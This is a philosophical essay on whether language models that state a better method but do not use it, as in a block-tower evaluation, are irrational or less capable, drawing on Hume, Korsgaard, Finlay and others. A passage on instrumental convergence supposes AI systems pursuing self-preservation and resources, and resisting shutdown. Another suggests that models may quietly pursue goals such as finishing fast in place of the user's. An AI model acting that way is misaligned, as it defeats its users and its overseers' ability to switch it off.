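# Is an AI That Fails to Pursue Its Goals Irrational, or Only Less Capable?

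## What it means for an AI to fail at its own goal

Instrumental rationality means taking effective steps toward one's goals, whatever those goals are. Someone who decides to give up smoking is being instrumentally rational when he stops buying cigarettes. If he takes no steps at all, Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, calls him instrumentally irrational. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether such a person is really irrational or simply fails to get what he set out to get. The same question now arises for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. These models can also act, by issuing commands to other software, reading the results and continuing from there. They often describe the right way to do a task and then do it another way. Researchers have variously attributed this to faulty reasoning, missing ability,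 and goals other than the one in the instructions.

Suppose a model in a simulated world is told to build the highest tower it can from two of several blocks. It may measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The model measures each block once, writes that it should probably measure each one several times, uses the readings it has anyway, and stacks a pair that is not the tallest. This example simplifies a run reported in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of equal height.

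The second reading would have been worth taking. In that experiment, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the readings varied around the true height with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. With one reading of each block, a model choosing between a 9.5 cm block and a 10 cm block will pick the shorter one about 36% of the time. Averaging four readings of each lowers that to 23%, and averaging sixteen lowers it to 7%. The instructions put no limit on the number of readings. The model therefore had an easy way to pursue its goal better and wrote that it did, but did not use it.

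### Five explanations

The model may have falsely believed that a single reading was accurate enough, in which case building at once was sensible given what it believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes petrol into her tonic because she believes the bottle holds gin. We would ordinarily call her mistaken, not irrational. The model's remark about taking several measurements is evidence against this explanation, at least if what a model writes is a fair guide to what it believes.

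An AI that fails at its own goal may have lacked the skill or the computing power. In *Against All Reason*, the philosopher Finlay (2009) imagines trying to do what his end requires and falling over because his shoelaces are tied together. That makes him clumsy, incompetent, or unaware that his laces were tied, but not irrational. A model's failures can be harder to see. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that produce a correct method for solving a problem but cannot execute it. This weakness disappears when an outside program runs the method for them, and the survey treats it as a limit on what the model can carry out internally.

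In the tower case, it is hard to believe that the model was unable to measure the blocks a second time, since that takes the same command it had just issued for every block. In another run reported by Everitt and colleagues, where the task actually was to build one tall tower, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower possible.

A model can also know how to achieve its goal, be able to do it, and still not do it. People do ordinarily call this kind of failure "irrational" or "weak-willed", and researchers call it the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) illustrates it with Google's Gemma2 27B, on a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The model first wrote out a standard rule for such problems, which favours options that have given high rewards or that it has hardly tried, and calculated the numbers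 the rule needs. Its figures identified the right option in 89% of cases, but it did not reliably choose that option.

The term "belief-action gap" does not identify what causes the gap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the gap is the main source of error in every strong system tested, and divides it into failures to combine facts, capture by irrelevant cues, and bad choices of the next sub-goal. Failing to combine facts looks like missing skill, while capture by a cue looks more like distraction, which philosophers list among the things that make people irrational. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as they moved through simple grid worlds and found that the relevant information was often there, more reliably than the models' behaviour reflected it. They add that their measurements do not by themselves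 identify the cause of each failure.

The model's preferences may have been incoherent. Imagine that it prefers a careful job to a hasty one, a hasty job to a middling one, and a middling job to a careful one. However it builds the tower, there is another way it would prefer, so no way serves its preferences best. People call this irrational too, or, more mildly, confused. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip treat such incoherence as a paradigm case of irrationality. They give a similar example about beliefs, in which someone thinks that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs.

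Finally, the model may have been pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep outputs short and finish tasks promptly. If the model's goal was to finish quickly, taking one reading per block served it very well, and the poor tower was an acceptable tradeoff. People might call the model lazy or disobedient, but they would have no grounds for calling it irrational.

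### Goals, means, policies and capabilities

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step to something else. When a user asks a model to build a tower of blocks, knowing the heights of the blocks is plainly a step. The tower may also be only a means, because the model's final goal may be to do what users ask. The goal in the instructions is initially the user's, so a model that doesn't build the tower fails at its own goal only if it has adopted that goal.

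A means, in philosophers' broad sense, is any action or choice that helps to bring about an end. It may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or be part of it, as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata. It may also meet a precondition or prevent an obstacle. Some means are necessary and others are merely good. The usual statements of means-end irrationality concern means that the agent believes to be necessary. Wanting to get to Alaska and declining to fly is not obviously incoherent if one can go by sea. In the tower case, measuring again was not necessary, since with luck one reading per block is enough. The model took a worse means when a better one was available. Finlay allows in a note that this is arguably irrational as well, though he thinks his case against the charge could be extended to it. The example would fit the usual statements better if the instruction required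 the model to be ninety-nine per cent sure of its pair before building. With blocks of nearly equal height, repeated measurement would then be necessary.

A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. For a language model, the situation is the text in front of it. Capability is what a system could achieve on a task if it made full use of its knowledge, skill and computing resources. A trained model whose settings no longer change is a fixed policy, so the same text always yields the same probabilities. We can still make sense of what such a model "could" do by looking at its behaviour in other situations. If a model measures patiently when measuring is its whole task, it has shown that it can, and we can ask why it does not when it needs the measurements to build a tower.

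### Describing a failure and criticising it

"The model did not build the highest tower" is a description that we can check with a ruler. "Measuring again would have improved its chances" is also a description, though a more complicated one. "It ought to have measured again" is a criticism, because it holds the model to a standard. A user may mean this as a complaint about a product, like saying that a kettle ought to boil in three minutes, which doesn't accuse the kettle of being unreasonable. The philosophical dispute is about a stronger criticism, that an agent violates a requirement of reason if it has a goal and neglects the means to it. The supposed requirement is the instrumental norm, that anyone who has an end and sees the necessary means ought to take them or give up the end.

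"Irrational" can express either of the two kinds of statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere from what the agent ought, or has reason, to do. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start it, and intends to press the button has coherent attitudes, but few people would conclude that he ought to press it. The encyclopedia's *Structural Rationality* describes the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall's stronger view that neglecting the means to one's ends breaches a requirement of coherence, but that nothing follows about what one has reason to do. Someone who agrees with Darwall can call the model incoherent and still leave open whether it had any reason to take a second reading.

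Two quite different positions are called "Humean", after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. One is instrumentalism, and Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, calls "Humean" a synonym for "instrumentalist". Instrumentalists hold that reason judges means and never final goals, so they can fault the model for neglecting a means to the tower, but not for wanting a tower or wanting to be done quickly.

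The sceptical Humean view, which some readers attribute to Hume himself, holds that reason does not require agents to do anything, not even to take the means to their ends. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) finds arguments for this view in Hume's text. Anyone who accepts them can say that the model had a false belief or a weak desire for height, but not that its action was contrary to reason.

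### What hangs on the classification

Two claims in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) depend on how these failures are classified. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at means-end reasoning, so it matters whether a system is less intelligent if it recognises the means to its goal but does not use them. If it is, high intelligence already includes a readiness to act. If it is not, intelligence and final goals do not fully describe an agent, because two systems could match in both and differ in how hard they try. And if failing to use a means always shows that the system had some other goal, then no system ever fails to pursue its goals, and "final goal" in the thesis means only whatever goal fits the system's behaviour.

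Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The prediction depends on agents using the means they identify. A system that worked out that being switched off would end its project, but did nothing to prevent it, would be an exception, however good its reasoning.

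## Hume's claim that reason makes no demands on action

Both "Humean" positions are based on the same few pages of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing what someone does. "Passion" was his word for desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. He was arguing against the common view that passion and reason are in combat and that a rational creature ought to let reason win.

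### The two arguments

The first argument has three premises.

1. All reasoning is either demonstrative or probable. Demonstrative reasoning concerns abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact that we learn only from experience, above all what causes what.
2. Demonstrative reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.
3. Probable reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.

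It follows that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Hume supports the second premise with the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much money will pay his debt. The arithmetic affects his conduct only through what he learns from it about causes and effects. To support the third premise, Hume argues that we want something when we expect pleasure from it, and then come to want whatever we find will bring it about. We use reasoning to find the connection, and our actions change with what we find, but the original desire moves us to act. Someone who cared about neither of two things would not start to care on learning that one causes the other.

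Hume then argues that reason cannot prevent actions either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and any impulse that could do that could also produce an action on its own. Reason supplies no such impulse, so only another passion can hold a passion back. Here he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

His second argument is about truth.

1. A passion does not represent anything.
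2. Only something that represents can be true or false, since truth and falsehood consist in an idea's agreeing or disagreeing with the thing it copies.
3. Reason deals only in truth and falsehood.

Hume argues that no passion can conflict with reason, because a passion doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. His anger, he writes, no more refers to something else than his being thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall does. He repeats the argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, and extends it to actions. He concludes that actions may be "laudable or blameable" but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

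A sceptic about the instrumental norm needs the second argument more than the first. Even if reasoning alone cannot move us, we might still act unreasonably, just as a driver can break a speed limit that has no power to slow the car. The second argument is meant to show that reason sets no standard for action that we could violate.

### Two ways to be unreasonable

Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In the first, the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. In the second, we choose means that are insufficient for our end because we are wrong about causes and effects. Even then, he adds, the judgment is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. He later gives an example of both errors. He wrongly thinks a distant fruit is delicious, and then he chooses a way of reaching it that will not work.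 He says that no other kind of error can enter into our reasonings about action.

For Hume, a preference is contrary to reason only if it involves a false judgment. He writes that he would not be going against reason if he would sooner see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger, if he chose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or if he preferred what he admits is his lesser good. A trivial good can sometimes produce a stronger desire than a greater good, and he finds this no more remarkable than a well-placed one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds.

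The lesser-good example is close to the knowing-doing gap but not quite the same. A man who orders a third drink, knowing he would be better off without it, may be taking excellent means to what he wants most at that moment. The model in the tower case, by contrast, has a goal and knows a good means to it but does not use it. Hume does not describe anyone like that in his paragraph, so we have to infer his verdict from his general claims.

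Hume ends the paragraph by saying that a passion must come with some false judgment in order to be unreasonable, and when he introduces the case of insufficient means, he includes the mistake about causes. One sentence could mislead us if taken by itself, because it suggests that the understanding may condemn a passion that "chuses means insufficient for the end" whether or not the agent has made a mistake. An instrumentalist might rely on it. But a model that correctly judges that it should measure again, and then doesn't, has made no false judgment.

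Hume may have thought such cases rare. He writes that our passions give way "without any opposition" the moment we see that a means will not work. This is a claim about human psychology, though, and he allowed for exceptions. Millgram points to another passage in the *Treatise*, which suggests that a person already on the way somewhere may well still want to get there after they no longer have a reason to go.

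### The persimmon on the refrigerator

Millgram proposes interpreting Hume's phrase "slave of the passions" by looking at what the two arguments would prove if they were valid. Both would prove that there is no practical reasoning at all, meaning no reasoning whose conclusion is itself a desire or an intention, rather than the instrumentalist's view that all practical reasoning is about means. The image of the slave also fits this reading better. If instrumentalism were true, reason would produce new desires that the agent must adopt or else be irrational, so reason would be giving the passions orders, which a slave does not do to a master.

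Millgram illustrates the consequences with a persimmon, a fruit that tastes chalky until it is ripe. Suppose he wants one because he expects it to be delicious, then learns that it is unripe and goes on wanting it. Or suppose he remembers that the corner shop has no ripe persimmons and still intends to go there for one. Or suppose he realizes that he can have a persimmon by taking it from the top of the refrigerator, and wants nothing else more, but doesn't come to want or intend to fetch it. On the view Millgram finds in Hume, he makes no mistake in any of these cases. Most people's desires do respond to such information, and Millgram thinks evolution explains why, since organisms whose desires do so probably do better than others. But on this view, that responsiveness is a fact about how people are made, and someone who lacked it would not be irrational.

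Millgram borrows a similar figure from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who in 1986 imagined a being who can work out the means to her ends by reasoning about causes, but is not motivated by that reasoning. Millgram says that if there is no practical reasoning, she gets practical rationality right. Gemma2 27B is a little like her, because it calculated the best option but did not reliably choose it.

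Defenders of the instrumentalist reading reply that Hume says only that reason *alone* produces no action. They take him to mean that means-end reasoning must start from a desire. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so on this reading Hume's point would not be special to action. He takes Hume to mean that reasoning ends in a judgment, and that a passion, which is not a further step of reasoning, must then be added before anything happens. This seems right for the merchant, who finishes his arithmetic before he pays anyone.

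Millgram thinks that Hume's arguments, as they stand, beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will call it a third kind of reasoning, alongside the mathematical and the empirical. It is also not obvious that passions represent nothing, since real emotions seem to respond to how things are as well as prompt action.

Millgram attributes Hume's confidence to Hume's theory of ideas. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which get their content by resembling what they copy. Believing in a golden mountain and daydreaming about one involve the same picture, so they must differ in how vivid it is. Memories are more vivid than beliefs, and beliefs are more vivid than fancies. Desire has no place on this scale, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid without turning it into a desire, and a desire does not fade into a belief. Hume therefore had to treat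 desires as something other than pictures, with no content for reasoning to work on.

Few philosophers now accept that theory, and Millgram concludes that they cannot use the arguments that depend on it. Hume conceded in an appendix to the *Treatise* that ideas of the same object can differ in more than vividness. *Hume and instrumental reason*, however, argues that the sceptic can rebuild the arguments on assumptions at the core of modern instrumentalism. If this works, it creates a problem for instrumentalists, because the assumptions they use to argue that reason cannot judge final goals would also imply that it cannot judge the choice of means.

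Michael Smith offers a different diagnosis in *Humean Rationality*. A valid derivation corresponds to the step from believing some premises to believing what follows from them, but not to the step from wanting an end to wanting the means. Smith suggests that Hume became a sceptic about practical reason because he took the rationality of a mental step to depend on such a derivation. The same thought made Hume a sceptic about induction, the inference from past experience to new cases, so anyone who reaches scepticism about practical reason this way must also give up the rationality of learning from experience. Smith thinks we can decline to follow Hume, and whether an instrumental norm can be defended is a separate question from what Hume believed.

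### Was Hume really a sceptic?

Jean Hampton read Hume the same way as Millgram in the same year. Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, quotes her as saying that on Hume's view someone who fails to act to achieve his ends, and has no desire to do what they require, "violates no rational standards of action". Hampton explains this differently from Millgram. A rule requiring everyone to take the means to their ends would bind people whatever they wanted, and she thinks Hume saw no room for such rules in a purely natural world. In her view, he understood this better than the modern instrumentalists who claim to follow him, because they reject binding rules about ends but rely on a binding rule about means.

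Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, agrees that Hume refuses to call actions rational, but denies that this leaves a gap. Hume explains action by beliefs and desires, and the explanation is complete without a verdict on whether the action was rational. Sugden also finds this account compatible with current work in experimental psychology and behavioural economics. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, similarly holds that the theories of practical rationality that philosophers call Humean descend from Hume's views, but that Hume seems to have had no such theory himself.

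On the other side, Radcliffe (1997) argues in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument* that Hume does have an instrumentalist theory, on which reason's only practical function is to tell agents the means to their ends. She relies on the passage about how desire spreads, where Hume says that our actions vary with our reasoning, and on his discussion of animals, where he writes that when we adapt means to ends we "are guided by reason and design". She adds that instrumentalism need not take the form Immanuel Kant gave it, a command to take the necessary means to one's ends.

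These passages show that Hume gave reasoning a large part in what people do, which Millgram can accept. He notes that for Hume other kinds of reasoning affect our passions as well. For instance, when we infer that a friend is miserable, sympathy tends to make us miserable too. Hume therefore recognised more practical reasoning than an instrumentalist does if "practical" covers any reasoning that makes a difference to action, but none if it covers only reasoning with a conclusion that binds the will. On Radcliffe's definition, reason *tells* agents the means, and one can accept this without saying that anyone who ignores the information is irrational. Her evidence supports calling Hume an instrumentalist in this weak sense, but it does not identify a rule that the man with the persimmon has broken.

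Two other critics look for more in Hume than advice about means. Kong argues that readers who think Hume had no conception of practical reason mostly come to him from Kant. They expect an account of practical reason to include authoritative commands, and they find none in Hume. Kong thinks Hume did have a conception of practical reason, in which reasoning helps people articulate and affirm the values they share. But on Kong's reading, Hume has no universally binding procedures for deciding what to do, and he could say no more against the man with the persimmon than he could on Millgram's reading.

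Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality* (also the title of Smith's paper), argues that Hume's theory is normative and extends to ends, against John Rawls, who thought that Hume merely described how people fit means to ends. Rawls had noted that deliberation, as Hume describes it, can do more than correct beliefs. It can make a vague desire specific, order competing desires so that each gets its turn, and weight them when they cannot all be satisfied. Tasset argues that weighing great ends such as freedom and security against each other involves more than finding means. He also cites the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where Hume says that reason and sentiment concur in almost all moral conclusions. Tasset counts Kieran Setiya among the recent writers who broadly accept the instrumentalist reading of Hume. Persu, in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*, uses Setiya's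 and Hampton's essays on Hume to ask whether Hume's view amounts to scepticism.

The *Enquiry* supports readers of this kind better than the *Treatise* does. Millgram allows that Hume may have changed his mind, and finds a distinctly instrumentalist argument in the *Enquiry*'s first appendix. The sceptical reading of the *Treatise* seems to me stronger, because it takes the conclusions of both arguments at face value. Tasset himself grants that, for Hume, deliberation cannot by itself awaken or eliminate a passion. He does show that Hume had standards for conduct, though they do not come from reason alone.

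### Criticism without a rule of reason

Although Hume thinks reason makes no demands on action, he still finds fault with people who never get round to anything. In *Of natural abilities*, he treats the usual distinction between moral virtues and natural abilities, such as good sense, as largely a dispute about words. He argues that we value intelligence and prudence chiefly because they are useful to whoever has them. No plan succeeds without prudence, he says, however good the planner's intentions. Likewise, he thinks we value industry, perseverance, patience, vigilance and constancy only for their usefulness in the conduct of life, and that irresolution is a vice only because it ruins us and makes us unfit for business and action.

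This lets the sceptic criticise the man who leaves his persimmon on the refrigerator. If he is generally like that, he will get little of what he wants, and we can call him listless or irresolute. The criticism is about the trait's effect on his life, not about whether he contradicted himself or broke a rule imposed by his desire for the fruit.

The standard behind the criticism is a feeling, corrected for the critic's own position. Radcliffe points to a passage in which Hume describes a man whose main merit is his skill in business. Hume esteems the man at once, although the man's success affects Hume only through sympathy. Sympathy is stronger towards people near us, so we correct for this when judging character by taking a general point of view, which Tasset, following Rawls, calls that of the "judicious spectator". From there, we judge lasting qualities of character and treat actions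 mainly as signs of them. One careless run is therefore weak evidence that a language model is careless, just as one careless afternoon would be for a person.

Hume also thinks abilities can deserve credit even though they are involuntary. His reply to critics is that constancy and fortitude are involuntary too, and he asks why virtue and vice should not be as involuntary as beauty and deformity. The one practical difference he allows is that praise, blame, reward and punishment can change how justly people act but will do little to make a foolish man wise. This difference is smaller for language models, since developers use rewards in training to improve their skill as well as their diligence.

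Hume treats weakness of will separately, as a conflict between two kinds of desire. Calm desires, such as kindness to children or a general appetite for what is good, disturb us so little that we mistake them for reason. Others are violent, such as resentment of an injury or fear of an immediate danger. Hume says that strength of mind is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones, and that nobody has it all the time. The smoker who resolves to stop but keeps buying cigarettes lacks strength of mind, because his craving prevails over his calmer wish to be healthy. The man with the persimmon has no craving to resist, so his fault, if he has one, is closer to a lack of what Hume calls activity or application.

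A sceptic about the instrumental norm can no longer criticise an agent by pointing out that his own goal commits him to a step he refuses to take. Hume's criticism comes instead from a spectator who sees where irresolution leads. The irresolute man may not share the spectator's disapproval, and Hume has no argument that he is inconsistent if he doesn't.

### The tower again

Hume wrote about creatures with feelings, and a language model may have none. We can still apply his view by using "passion" to mean whatever disposes the model to take one action over another. The instruction to build the highest tower describes a tower, but the disposition to build one is not a claim, so it can't be true or false, just as anger can't in Hume's example.

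Suppose the model falsely believed that one reading of each block was enough. This is the kind of mistake about means that Hume describes, and of the five explanations, only this one by itself involves an error that reason can correct. Some arithmetic about noisy readings would refute the belief, and acting on it by taking single readings and building at once was not a further error. Hume says he is "more to be lamented than blam'd" when he does not know the proper means to what he wants.

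If the model lacked the skill or computing power, it lacked a natural ability. A model that lacks judgment will tend to form false beliefs, which reason can correct. But a model can write out a correct method and be unable to execute it without believing anything false. It is then a worse builder, just as a person with a bad memory may be a worse witness.

The sceptical Humean departs furthest from ordinary speech when the model knew that it should measure again, could have done so, and did not. On this view, the model's judgment was correct and its action was neither rational nor irrational. The model lacked patience or perseverance, not capability. Hume would still list patience beside intelligence among the useful qualities of a mind, and someone choosing a model to build towers would be sensible to look for both.

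The sceptic would also find nothing contrary to reason in a model with circular preferences. Inconsistent beliefs, like those of the self-styled great cook with the overcooked eggs, must include at least one that is false, but preferences cannot be true or false. As Sugden states Hume's position, desires have no propositional content, so the consistency tests we apply to propositions do not apply to them. A sceptic can still object to circular preferences if they leave an agent dithering or keep it from getting what it wants.

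If the model's goal was to finish quickly, it did not fail to take the means to its goal, but the user can still complain. Hume thought that we approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others, and a model that rushes the building is of little use to someone who wanted a tall tower.

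## Whether a rule of means-end rationality can be broken

A Humean sceptic can call the model in the tower case impatient, but cannot say that it broke a rule of reason. Most philosophers think there is such a rule, and Finlay, who disagrees, reports that many of them find it unthinkable to deny this. But the rule is hard to state, and on some accounts of what it is to have a goal, nobody could break it.

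### The narrow norm and the wide norm

Under the narrow form of the instrumental norm, if you have an end and believe that a certain means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means. Under the wide form, you ought either to take the means or to give up the end, so you violate the norm only if you keep the end while neglecting the means.

In the stricter version of the tower case, the model must be ninety-nine per cent sure of its pair before building. To tell a 9.5 cm block from a 10 cm one with that confidence, it would have to average about forty-two readings of each. If the model adopts the goal and works this out, but builds after one reading of each block while still aiming at ninety-nine per cent, it breaks both the wide and the narrow norm. If it instead decides that so many readings are not worth the trouble and settles for a pair that is probably the tallest, it complies with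 the wide norm but not the narrow one, because it ought to have measured for as long as it had the goal.

Finlay thinks the wide form is more reasonable. He imagines intending to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary when the only way to get one is to steal it. Under the narrow norm he ought to steal it, but the sensible thing is to give up on the ring.

Philosophers call a related problem "bootstrapping". *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) points out that if intending an end gave us a reason to take the means, we could create reasons simply by an act of will. One might reply that only ends we *should* have give us reasons to take the means. But Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, objects that this reply cannot explain what is rational about the clever pursuit of a bad end, and he offers the wide form as the solution.

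The wide norm seems to permit some odd ways of complying with it. A model that convinced itself that one reading gives ninety-nine per cent certainty would no longer be neglecting a means it believed necessary. Finlay, who credits Mark Schroeder with noticing this option, sets it aside because nobody recommends it as rational. Dropping the end may also be open to objection. Darwall notes that abandoning a desire is at odds with acting to satisfy it, so Humeans can say that someone who has a desire has a reason not to abandon it.

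It is also unclear what counts as having an end. Finlay argues that wanting something is not enough. Someone who values world peace may believe that the only means to it is to slaughter half the world's population. He will lose hope of peace, but it would be unreasonable to demand that he stop valuing it. Intending is different because it involves a commitment to act. Finlay therefore settles on a version of the wide norm about intentions, under which anyone who intends an end and believes that an action is necessary for it ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end. If several actions would do, the agent ought to intend to take one of them.

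### Korsgaard's argument

Neither form of the norm has any use if nobody can have an end and knowingly neglect the means. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that Hume and his followers must accept that nobody can.

1. An agent's end is whatever the agent wants most.
2. What an agent wants most is whatever it has the strongest motive to pursue, and what it actually does shows what that is.
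3. So, whatever an agent does, it is pursuing its end.
4. A rule can guide an agent only if the agent could break it.
5. So a rule that agents should take the means to their ends cannot guide anyone.

Humeans can easily explain failures caused by false beliefs, so Korsgaard sets those aside. Her example is Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. Howard knows this and admits that he would be better off having the treatment and living longer, but he refuses because injections horrify him. Most people would call him irrational. But if his conduct shows what his end is, then his end was to avoid injections, and refusing the treatment was an effective means to it.

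In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard considers two ways for Humeans to separate ends from conduct. They could define Howard's end as what he has *reason* to want, but Humeans deny that reason can judge final goals. Or they could define it as what he *really* wants, rather than what he wants at the moment. Korsgaard argues that they would then need a further rule that people ought to pursue what they really want even when something tempts them not to. She concludes that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless something also requires us to have certain ends. She therefore rejects as incoherent the familiar view that practical reason requires only that we take the means to our ends.

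The second step is the easiest to doubt. It may not be Hume's view, since he says that people sometimes choose means that are not enough to achieve their ends. They could not do that if their ends were whatever their actions served.

### The king whom nobody disobeys

In *The Little Prince*, Antoine de Saint-Exupéry describes a king who insists on obedience and gets it by commanding only what will happen anyway. When the prince yawns, the king forbids it. When the prince explains that he can't help it, the king orders him to yawn. When the prince is too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac to find out when the sun will set, and promises to command it then, at about twenty to eight.

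Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, explains Korsgaard's complaint with the example of a king who commands people to do only what he expects them to do anyway. Nobody disobeys him, but he has no authority over anyone, and a theory of rationality that approved whatever people did would be equally useless. Hubin does not think the possibility of disobedience is quite the right test, however. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving someone electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who refused to press the button because he would not harm an innocent person was following a rule, although he could not have broken it by pressing the button. The king lacks authority because he bases his commands on what he expects people to do regardless of them.

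Economists do something similar when they treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, a doctrine known as revealed preference. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold likes variety, so he pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the jacuzzi again. He behaves just like someone whose preferences really are circular, who prefers the sauna to the jacuzzi, the pool to the sauna, and the jacuzzi to the pool. An economist who goes by behaviour alone can always find preferences that make sense of what someone did. Hubin concludes that, on this doctrine, nobody can fail to maximise their own utility. He blames the doctrine rather than the instrumental norm, because Humeans can define ends in another way.

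Hubin distinguishes what people do from what they pursue, and both from what they value for its own sake. Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels with her overbearing mother, but she neither wants nor pursues quarrels. Or suppose she pursues harmony because she believes it will eventually lead to a healthier relationship, which she values for its own sake. In fact, only standing up to her mother would achieve that. A Humean can advise Amelia to act differently, because neither what she does nor what she pursues determines what she values for its own sake.

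But Amelia has a false belief about the means, and Hubin grants that her mistake need not count against her rationality. The example shows that a person's conduct can fail to serve her ends, but not that anyone can knowingly neglect a means. In a note, Hubin describes the error that the tower case requires, in which an agent acts in a way that would not achieve her ends even if the world were exactly as she believes.

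Hubin answers Korsgaard's demand for a further rule with an analogy from law. A statute is valid if legislators passed it in accordance with more basic rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that the most basic rule of a legal system is itself neither valid nor invalid. People accept it, and "valid" means standing in the right relation to it. Hubin holds that our final goals are likewise neither rational nor irrational. On his view, calling an action rational means that it suitably serves those goals, and no rule has to endorse the goals first.

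This makes the charge of irrationality much weaker than Korsgaard wants. Hubin says he would urge people with fundamentally Nazi values to act against their reasons, in this sense of "reasons". In *What's Special About Humeanism*, he also concedes that people undeniably sometimes have no motivation to do what they judge they have most reason to do. Humeans therefore cannot claim that the reasons they recognise always motivate. At best they can claim that these reasons always motivate practically rational agents, and rival theories can claim the same of theirs.

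### Wanting more and being moved less

Hubin separates ends from conduct, but he does not explain what happens inside someone like Howard. Sinhababu (2011) does so in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* by distinguishing a desire's standing strength, which persists even in dreamless sleep, from its force at a particular moment. Seeing or vividly imagining something can increase the force of a desire for it without changing the desire's standing strength. The needle is close and Howard pictures it vividly, but he pictures being sixty only faintly.

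Suppose the standing strength of Howard's desire for a long life is 10 and that of his aversion to injections is 4. If seeing the needle triples the aversion's momentary force to 12, he refuses the injections. Sinhababu holds that momentary forces determine what an agent does, but that the rational action is the one with the greatest expected satisfaction of the agent's desires, measured by their standing strengths. On this view, Howard's refusal is irrational because he wants the injections more on balance.

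Sinhababu thinks standing strengths are real because they explain what people would do in other circumstances. Learning how to meet old friends would motivate him more than learning where to get chewing gum, and learning where to get Styrofoam would not motivate him at all. Similarly, a smoker trying to quit may avoid smoky rooms because he knows the smoke would intensify his craving. He has a stronger motive to smoke in a bar than while jogging, though he has no better reason to do so.

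To make this reply, Sinhababu has to give up a traditional argument for the Humean view. According to that argument, it is rational for you to do something only if you are most motivated to do it, and you are most motivated to do what you desire most, so it is always rational to do what you desire most. Howard is not most motivated to have the injections, so by the first premise, he would not be irrational to go without them. Sinhababu drops the premise and urges Humeans to argue that their view of rationality fits our intuitions best.

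Korsgaard will still ask why Howard's standing desires should have authority over the fear that moved him. Sinhababu replies that Humeans need not consider the desire that moves someone the rational one. This reply shows that his position is consistent, but it gives Howard no reason to side with his standing desires if he doesn't already care about them. The sceptical Humean can accept Sinhababu's whole account of Howard's psychology without calling Howard's refusal contrary to reason.

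### Finlay's dilemma

Finlay denies that anyone can break the instrumental norm, without relying on the claim that conduct reveals our ends. He proposes two conditions for a command of reason. It must be possible to disobey it, and anyone who reasons must be able to see that it is reasonable to expect obedience. He argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both. People can easily disobey a norm about desires, but as the world peace example shows, it is not reasonable to expect them to comply. A norm about intentions is entirely reasonable, but nobody can disobey it.

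Finlay's argument for that last claim begins with what it is to intend something. Suppose someone wants to spot a kitten on a dark floor, so as not to tread on it, and believes that he must turn on the light. He also knows this will startle the fish. He doesn't intend to startle the fish, so we don't intend everything we know we are doing. But Finlay thinks means differ from side effects, because to intend something is to be disposed to direct one's efforts towards it. On his view, someone who is trying to spot the kitten, and believes he can do so only by turning on the light, will direct his efforts towards turning it on. If he doesn't, he isn't trying to spot the kitten.

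Defenders of the norm offer examples of people who seem to break it. A woman in one of Korsgaard's papers is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters, but walks away in terror at the last moment. A smoker resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay says he cannot imagine the smoker lighting up while still intending never to smoke again. The smoker may have given up his resolution, replaced it with a resolution to make this cigarette his last, or kept only a wish to stop. If he had only resolved to stop at some point, he has not yet neglected a necessary means, because he can still stop tomorrow.

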